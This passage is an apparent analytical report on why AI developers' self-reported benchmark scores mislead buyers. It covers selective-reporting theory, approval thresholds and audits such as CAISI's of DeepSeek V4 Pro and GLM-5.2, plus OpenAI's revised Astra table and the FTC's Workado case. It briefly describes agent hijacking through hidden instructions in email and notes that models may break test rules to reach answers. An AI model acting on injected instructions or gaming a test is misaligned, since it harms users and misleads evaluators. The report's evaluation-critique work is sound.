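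Buyers' distrust of silence fails to force developers to disclose poor results when buyers don't know which developers have results, a problem that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines. Suppose two developers whose models scored 20 and 40 stay silent, along with four that never ran the test and whose models would average 50. Buyers who can't tell the six apart would expect a score of about 43 from each. The developer with 40 therefore does better by staying silent, and the one with 20 gets credit for about 23 points it didn't earn.

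AI buyers often cannot see which benchmarks a developer has run in its own laboratory, which weakens the pressure to disclose. A regulator can restore that pressure by requiring every applicant to run a particular test or to list all the tests it has run. Without such a rule, assuming the worst about everything a developer leaves out would be a mistake. For example, Anthropic did not name the probable outside grader of Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score, although naming it would have made the claim stronger.

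### When a chosen result can still be informative

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selective reporting sometimes helps the person judging the evidence. They compared an evaluator who sees a random result with one who sees the best of several and knows how many there were. The second evaluator can correct for the inflation, so how informative the report is depends on how widely the best result varies around its own average.

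That depends on the shape of the noise. The table applies their result to a score with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer upper tail, and an exponential distribution has many small values and a long tail of large ones.

| Shape of the noise | Average inflation from taking the best of ten | Standard deviation of one run | Standard deviation of the best of ten |
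|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8 points | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Gumbel | 4.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Exponential | 4.8 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

With normal noise, very high results are so rare that the best of ten runs usually falls in a narrow range. An evaluator who subtracts 3.8 points from it gets a better estimate than a single random run would give. With exponential noise, the best run is more likely to be an extreme outlier, so selecting it makes the estimate worse. With Gumbel noise, picking the best run raises every score by the same amount on average and leaves the spread unchanged.

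Some examiners deliberately let candidates select what they are judged on. In the *agrégation*, the French competition for teaching posts, a candidate draws a couple of subjects at random and chooses the one that suits them better. Di Tillio and colleagues also describe cases in which an evaluator does best by agreeing to look at only one result. The applicant then pays for many runs to find a good one, and the evaluator gets much of the benefit without reading every result.

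This result is valid, but it offers little comfort to someone reading a product page. Seeing all ten scores would still be better than seeing only the best one. The evaluator also has to know the number of runs. Suppose the partners think it equally likely that a score comes from one run or is the best of ten. Even after they subtract the average inflation, their error has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is larger than for one honest run. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in an earlier draft under the same title, likewise found that uncertainty about the number of tries tends to hurt the evaluator. They also found an exception to the need for foresight. An evaluator who starts out strongly inclined to reject can gain from selection without suspecting it, because the extra approvals may include more good products than bad ones.

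The form of selection matters too. A developer that publishes a result only if it clears some bar is truncating its results. With normal noise, truncation harms the evaluator, although reporting the best of a known number of results helps. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and a colleague studied a simpler model of clinical trials in *Persuasion bias in science*. When approval was costly enough, the evaluator was worse off if researchers chose subjects who would respond well or reported outcomes selectively, but better off if researchers used what they knew about patients' baseline health to decide who got the treatment.

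Apart from that exception for a strongly sceptical evaluator, the favourable cases depend on the evaluator making the right correction, which real people may not do. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested a version of the theory on volunteers in a laboratory. Those playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The volunteers playing researchers always gained from being able to manipulate their samples.

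### Making a bluff unprofitable

Besides interpreting the evidence it receives, a regulator can set a standard that deters some applicants. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived such a standard from the applicant's costs and profits.

An applicant pays c for a trial before it knows the result, and approval is worth b. If it knows that its product does not work, it can win approval only through a false positive, which happens with probability α. Its expected profit is therefore αb − c. Bluffing loses money on average when

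α < c/b

With c = 1 and b = 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Under a conventional 5% test, a bluffing applicant expects to gain 2.5 for an outlay of 1, so it should apply. Under a 1% test, it expects to gain only 0.5, so it should not. The evidence required depends on how much money is at stake, so one fixed standard will be too loose for some products and too strict for others. If approval were worth only 5, a false-positive rate just under 20% would deter bluffers, and a 5% test would turn away good products for no benefit.

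*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when a regulator ignores how much a company gains from approval. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 5% of the useless drugs tested and 80% of the effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company makes $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the same test would produce a pool of approved drugs in which 56% were useless.

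The regulator can apply the rule without guessing how many applicants are bluffing. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier draft of the theory, justifies this by pointing out that good ideas are scarce while the supply of bad ones is almost unlimited. A regulator that expects a larger share of good ideas should be somewhat more lenient, letting in a few slightly harmful products to approve good ones more often. As its estimate of the share of bad ideas approaches 100%, its best standard approaches c/b.

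Real values of c/b vary widely. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) divided an average cost of $119.2 million for final-stage drug trials by an estimated $802 million in profit and got a threshold of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the threshold fell to 2.7%. Bates and colleagues assumed a cheaper $50 million trial programme, since a bluffer would choose small trials, and compared simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's standards. Requiring two successful trials deterred bluffing for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion. Under a much looser standard, which required only one success in two trials, a placebo that would be worth $10 billion if approved had an expected profit of $444 million.

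*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) extended the analysis to applicants who have only private beliefs about their product, and checked the model against public data on drug approvals. It also found that the regulator has to choose its standard based on who will apply and what they will report.

### Where the threshold is fragile

The simple rule assumes that the applicant knows its product fails, cares only about average profit and faces costs and rewards that the regulator also knows. Bates and colleagues show that the rule still deters applicants who dislike risk and know their product fails, but it may also deter some with good products. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) likewise treats the regulator's error rate as depending jointly on the regulator's test, the companies' private information and their appetite for risk.

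Uncertainty about quality is harder to handle, because a developer may not know whether its model is good enough. Tetenov's rule still works for such applicants under certain conditions, one of which is that profits do not rise faster and faster with quality. In his counterexample, an applicant thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be a great success. Approval would earn it nothing if the product is harmful and 10 if it is a success, and a trial costs 0.5. The applicant expects to gain 0.34 by going ahead, while the regulator expects a loss. AI developers may often resemble this applicant, since even a small chance of having the leading model can make many applications worthwhile.

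c may also be far smaller than b. The Center for AI Safety limits spending on Fable 5 to $150 per project, so running the model on all 240 projects would cost at most $36,000, before the cost of human grading. If a favourable score brought in $36 million in profit, c/b would be at most 0.1%, counting only the cost of running the model. A regulator could raise c by charging a fee. In the example with b = 50, a fee of 4 would raise the applicant's cost to 5 and the threshold to 10%. But a high fee would also keep out small developers with good models and little cash.

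Repeated testing doesn't necessarily break the rule. Tetenov notes in his slides that if one attempt at full price loses money on average, so do many. But the rule can fail when later attempts are cheaper than the first. Suppose the regulator uses a 1% test, which is below the 2% threshold. The first attempt costs 1, but each further attempt costs only 0.01 because the developer has already set up the test. Ten attempts cost 1.09 and give a useless model a 9.6% chance of passing at least once. That chance is worth 4.8, so the bluff earns about 3.7 on average, and even three attempts would be profitable.

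Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a matching conclusion about researchers who test several hypotheses. The regulator needs no correction if costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, but it should tighten the standard if all the costs are fixed. It could, for example, use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so it must know how many tests were run. With ten tests and a 2% limit, each test would have to meet a 0.2% standard.

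### Counting every attempt

A regulator can allow unlimited attempts if it keeps a running total that includes the failures. Bates and colleagues use e-values in their version of the approval rule. These are measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when the product does not work. If an applicant's reward is never more than the amount it paid times the e-value, an applicant whose product does not work cannot expect to earn back more than it paid. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this result to applicants who pay once to enter, keep collecting data and stop whenever they like.

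In the partners' floor-plan test, for example, the evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 9 while each failure divides it by 9. For an incapable model, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, so more attempts do not build up evidence on average. If the evidence must reach 81, the model needs two more passes than failures. An incapable model has only a 1 in 81 chance of getting there, however often it tries. With b = 50, that chance is worth about 0.6, which is less than the entry cost of 1 even if every later attempt is free. A capable model gets there after two or three attempts on average.

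Approval can also come in stages. The regulator could grant a limited licence worth 4.5 when the evidence first reaches 9, and an extension worth 40.5 when it reaches 81. An incapable model has at most a 1 in 9 chance of earning the licence and a 1 in 81 chance of earning the extension. With such a model, each is worth at most 0.5 on average, so a developer who bluffs can at best break even. Chugg and colleagues cite Velasevic and colleagues, who use tests of this kind in contracts that protect customers from an AI provider that secretly downgrades its model.

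The guarantee holds only if every attempt is counted and each one uses new tasks. If the developer can discard failures, even an incapable model will eventually pass twice. If the developer sees the same floor plans every time, it can tune the model to them, and later passes are no longer independent evidence. A regulator that wants to use this rule therefore has to run the attempts itself or have someone it trusts record each one before the developer knows the result.

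## What developers' own results show and leave out

When a developer launches a model, buyers usually see a table of scores the developer has put together rather than a record of every attempt. Outsiders who rerun individual tests from these tables often get similar numbers. But the developer chooses which tests to include, and that choice can make a model look several months more advanced than it does on tests that others choose.

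### How a launch table is put together

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes 40 rows of test results for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and four models from Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI chose which tests to report, and it labels eight of them as internal, which means outsiders generally cannot rerun them. A developer's own tests can still be informative, and the results are not always favourable. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Because models might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built its own version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The newer version may be harder, or OpenAI may score it more strictly, but a buyer who saw only the public result would think much more highly of the model.

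OpenAI also chose the settings. Each score in the table is the highest that a model reached at any effort level. Different rows may come from different settings, so a customer who uses only one setting may not get every score in the column. The highest score may also be partly luck. With the spread between runs assumed in the earlier example, the best of five equally good effort levels would overstate the model's average by 2.9 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since more effort usually improves results.

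On two coding rows, Astra also received extra instructions about writing clean code, similar to those in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimise these instructions for the test. But the footnote covers only Astra's scores, so the other models probably did not receive them.

The competitors' scores come from several sources. For HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI tested Anthropic's models itself and used one of its own models as the grader. For BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, the scores for Anthropic's models reflect three changes to the test, and OpenAI does not say whether it made the same changes for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra and Sol ran in different harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 row.

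In OpenAI's table, no competitor has a score in 13 of the rows, and Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, has scores in only 17. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI lists Astra at 67.0, Fable 5 at 67.2 and Opus 5 at 68.1, with a dash for Fable 5.1. According to The Next Web, Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. Artificial Analysis may have published that score too late for OpenAI to include it at launch, so the dash does not prove that OpenAI hid anything.

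OpenAI included Artificial Analysis's general index, on which Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 4.5 points. Astra trails at least one competitor in five of the table's 40 rows. Publishing those five results goes against OpenAI's interest, so the partners can take them almost at face value.

The name of a test can mislead buyers too. The table gives Astra a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI's text suggests that this test counts misleading claims by the model about its own abilities, though a buyer might take the figure as the share of answers in which the model makes up facts. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%. Both results were large improvements on Sol's 12.2% and 92%. The two testers disagreed more about long documents. OpenAI's two rows on that subject show Astra far ahead of Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra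 had got worse at reasoning over long texts.

### Rerunning one test

The simplest check on a published score is to run the same test again. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own scores with the published ones.

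| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

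The standard error measures the chance error in Epoch AI's own score. Epoch AI divided each difference by this standard error and looked for results beyond 1.96 in either direction, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The result for GPT-5 was 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and no model's result was beyond 1. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

This is good evidence that developers do not make up their GPQA scores, but "rarely" is a strong word for a sample of one model from each of eight developers. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the comparison could detect only errors larger than roughly 4 to 6 points. If a developer had published the best of ten runs, which raised a score by 3.8 points in the earlier example, Epoch AI would more likely than not have missed it.

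The Mistral figure is also not a self-report. Mistral had published no GPQA score for that model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the seven self-reports are higher than Epoch AI's scores, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If developers' scores were as likely to fall below Epoch AI's as above, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in sixteen. The average difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so it may be due to chance, or developers may be giving themselves a small advantage.

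An error of one point would hardly affect the partners' decision. They should be more careful about assuming that scores on other benchmarks are as reliable. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so the harness has less influence than when an agent works for hours with software tools. Its questions are also public, so a developer that publishes a score knows that outsiders can check it.

### Two months behind, or eight

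A developer can report every score accurately and still lead buyers to overestimate its model. The clearest evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

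| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
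| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and nearly matched it on GPQA. But it fell 14 to 17 points behind on the last three benchmarks in the table, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, using hidden checks on the result. DeepSeek could not have reported a score on this private benchmark, but it could have sought one on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles that OpenAI included in its table for Astra.

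One possible explanation is that V4 Pro does better on tasks that appeared in its training. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, although a few outside parties may have seen the ARC tasks. But the cybersecurity benchmark is public, and V4 Pro did badly on it too, though CAISI estimated that score from part of the test. It seems at least as likely that the model is weaker at certain kinds of work and that DeepSeek's report featured other kinds.

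To turn nine scores into one measure, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which comes from the study of school exams. It estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In this case the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

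The formula gives each model a single ability score, even if the model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at cybersecurity. The result therefore depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, then did the same for the benchmarks within each subject. On the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts as much as all three mathematics contests together. That is a reasonable choice, but a buyer choosing a model for mathematics would rank V4 Pro much higher.

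CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. This is the most important difference between its suite and a launch table. CAISI was less careful in presenting the results. Its chart contrasting its tests with DeepSeek's shows only those on which V4 Pro lagged, and the mathematics results appear only in the full table.

Committing to a suite in advance also does not make it neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap between American and Chinese models with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap has stayed about the same. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a somewhat different figure from the UK's AI Security Institute, which put V4 Pro and another Chinese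 model, GLM-5.2, on a par with leading closed models that were four to seven months older.

The British estimate suggests that CAISI's eight months is a little too high, but even the British figure is well above the two months that DeepSeek's benchmarks implied. An outsider who confirmed DeepSeek's GPQA score would have learned very little about this gap. Finding it required running tests that DeepSeek had not chosen.

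### Subjects on which the developer reported nothing

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, five months after going public. It described the model as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and said its capability falls between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar amounts of computation.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) largely supports the first claim and contradicts the second. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than even the older Opus 4.6. The two sides again agreed about individual scores, as CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond.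 Comparing the two models only on such exams would not show a buyer that Opus 4.8 was much better at rewriting software.

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, about half what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored, although it was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time.

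Hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for an attacker. This would matter to the architects if they let an agent open messages from strangers. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software tailored attacks to the model, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

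The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building software attacks. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

A buyer who followed the unravelling argument and assumed the worst about each missing subject would have been right to worry about biology but not about hijacking. Z.ai may not have run these tests, or may not have thought its customers cared about them. When a result is missing, buyers should ask for a test and form no firm view of the model until they have the results.

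### Scores that changed after the launch

Published scores can also change without notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement. OpenAI put the page online shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September and then withdrew it. The company would not disclose its reasons but said they were unrelated to the scores. When the page came back that afternoon, several numbers were different, and some changed again over the next two days.

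| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

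FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI emphasized Astra's score of 97.6%, which stayed the same while the score for Fable 5.1 changed. Astra's lead therefore went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then, over two days, back to 9.8. The lead was largest when most readers could first open the page.

Other changes didn't make Astra look meaningfully better. OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, which made Astra look like less of an improvement. It also raised the HealthBench Professional scores of two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. On coding, it changed Astra's score from 57.7% to 57.9%, a difference too small to matter to anyone choosing a model.

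OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It told Forlini that it had made corrections so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". That fits one of the reversals, because Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It explains less well why a score would fall by nearly ten points and then return to exactly its original value.

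The experts Forlini consulted disagreed about how suspicious to be. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model, settings and grading often keep changing until a few days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, described how a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing, which the industry calls "benchmaxxing". In an earlier example, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had "fudged" its results for Llama 4.

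Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation of the hallucination score is right. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 100 items, the drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean about two fewer errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would mean 220 fewer, and the drop would need some other explanation.

Most of the altered numbers returned to their original values, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to deceive anyone. It does show that a comparison a buyer makes on Thursday afternoon can be out of date by Saturday. Chen would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, the partners should save a dated copy of any table they rely on.

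### What 40 technical reports contain

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models to see what developers publish in general, not only in the heavily scrutinized launch tables for the best-known models. He drew the reports at random, stratified by year, from 64 eligible ones linked in a widely used software library.

Only eight of the 40 reports contained any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports, while eight reran all the competing models under a single setup. Only the Mistral 7B report both reran its competitors and included outside testing. Just four of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards had any outside evaluation, so it has not become standard over time. The sample included the DeepSeek V4 report, which had none.

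Copying a competitor's score saves money, and a developer without access to the other model may have no alternative. But it can make a difference in testing look like a difference between models. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and limits on computation. A developer that tested its own model under generous conditions and copied its competitors' scores from CAISI would gain several points on them without improving its model.

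Rerunning every model under one setup removes that problem, but the developer still knows how to get the best out of its own model and has little reason to work as hard on a competitor's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A competitor that didn't know about the prompt, or didn't bother with it, would have published a lower score in good faith.

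Hardly any of the reports gave readers a way to judge how much luck affected the results. Four stated that the developer had trained its model more than once or gave a spread of results across training runs, and all four date from before 2024. The omission is understandable because training a large model twice is very expensive, but running a finished model through a test several times costs far less.

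These counts may contain errors, because AI models made the judgements and no human had checked them. Two models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements, while a program confirmed that each quotation they relied on was in the text. The first two agreed on whether there was any third-party evaluation in 93% of the reports, and on copied scores in 82%. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are probably the worst documented. But a report with no outside evaluation may describe a model that outsiders tested thoroughly after its release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

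### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

Many companies that sell AI products advertise a performance figure without publishing a technical report. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a case against one of them, Workado. The company sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate.

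Workado did not build or train the model in its AI-text detector and did not test it on the kind of text its customers submitted. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company claimed that the detector also worked on text from AI systems other than ChatGPT.

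The 98.3% was a real test result, but it applied only to academic text. The students who developed the model also published its best accuracy on non-academic text, which was 74.5%. Workado advertised the higher figure and left out the one that mattered to its customers. The students reported their results fairly and the seller distorted them, so a buyer who sees an impressive number in an advertisement should look for the original test.

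The FTC was also selective in what it reported. Its announcement put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model caught. That figure doesn't include how often the model wrongly flagged human writing, which a coin toss would do half the time.

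If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and half of its texts were by people, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human ones. A flag would then be quite strong evidence that an AI wrote the text, with a likelihood ratio of about 13. A clean result would have a ratio of about 0.5 and would be only weak evidence that a person did. Workado's advertised 98.3% would still be unsupported, since 74.5% is far lower, but the calculation suggests that decision-makers should also check a regulator's headline figure against the underlying document.

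The FTC gave final approval to a settlement with Workado in August 2025. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on the allegations, and CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that Workado did not admit wrongdoing. Under the terms in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado must have competent and reliable evidence before it makes any claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence and, within a day of making the claim, post a description of it on the product's web page. A buyer could sensibly ask any developer for the same kind of evidence and description.

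Later cases have involved cruder claims. In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two smaller firms over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists the firms had bought and resold at a markup. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

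*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes other cases, including one against Air AI, which sold AI-related business opportunities. The FTC accused the company of making unsupported claims about performance and earnings, and the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it no longer accepted that a company breaks the law merely by selling a tool that others could use to deceive people. DiResta concludes that the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products themselves but still pursues false claims about what they can do. None of the cases he discusses involves a leading developer's benchmark table, where every number may be accurate and a complaint would have to rest on what the developer left out.

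## How test settings make outside scores too low or too high

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to exaggerate a score, but it usually knows less about the model. The developer knows which settings it used in training and has good reason to use them in a test, unless it would gain from a low score. An evaluator that doesn't use those settings measures a weaker system than the one customers get. Outside scores can also be too high, because a model may have been trained on similar tasks or may break the test's rules to reach an answer.

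### Two settings that tripled a score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched in March 2026. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same levels. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

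ARC Prize tested every model in the same minimal harness to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who built software around it. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University that supports this choice. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July. This was a record, but the low score puzzled OpenAI because its model had already finished a Pokémon game using only what was on the screen. The company published its explanation on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

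The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for at most 42 grids. In a long game, Sol therefore lost the record of its early experiments with the controls as well as its reasoning about them.

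OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex keep it too. When a conversation gets too long, ChatGPT and Codex replace it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI reran the public games with both features on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI didn't score the features separately, so outsiders cannot tell which one mattered more.

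This self-report favoured OpenAI, but the people who ran the benchmark largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, even if they differed between developers, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

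The Decoder's headline was less careful, comparing Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. Sol's score came from the public games, but Opus 5's came from the "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol did better on them in the official harness, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private games. Because the difference between the two sets is so hard to predict, nobody could tell from these figures which model was better.

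### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two setups. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

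| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
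| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The adapter runs cost less at every effort level. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. In the standard harness, the effort level changed the score by as much as 45 points, so an evaluator who tried only "low" would have reported a very different score.

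ARC Prize explained that the standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, when each model has to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

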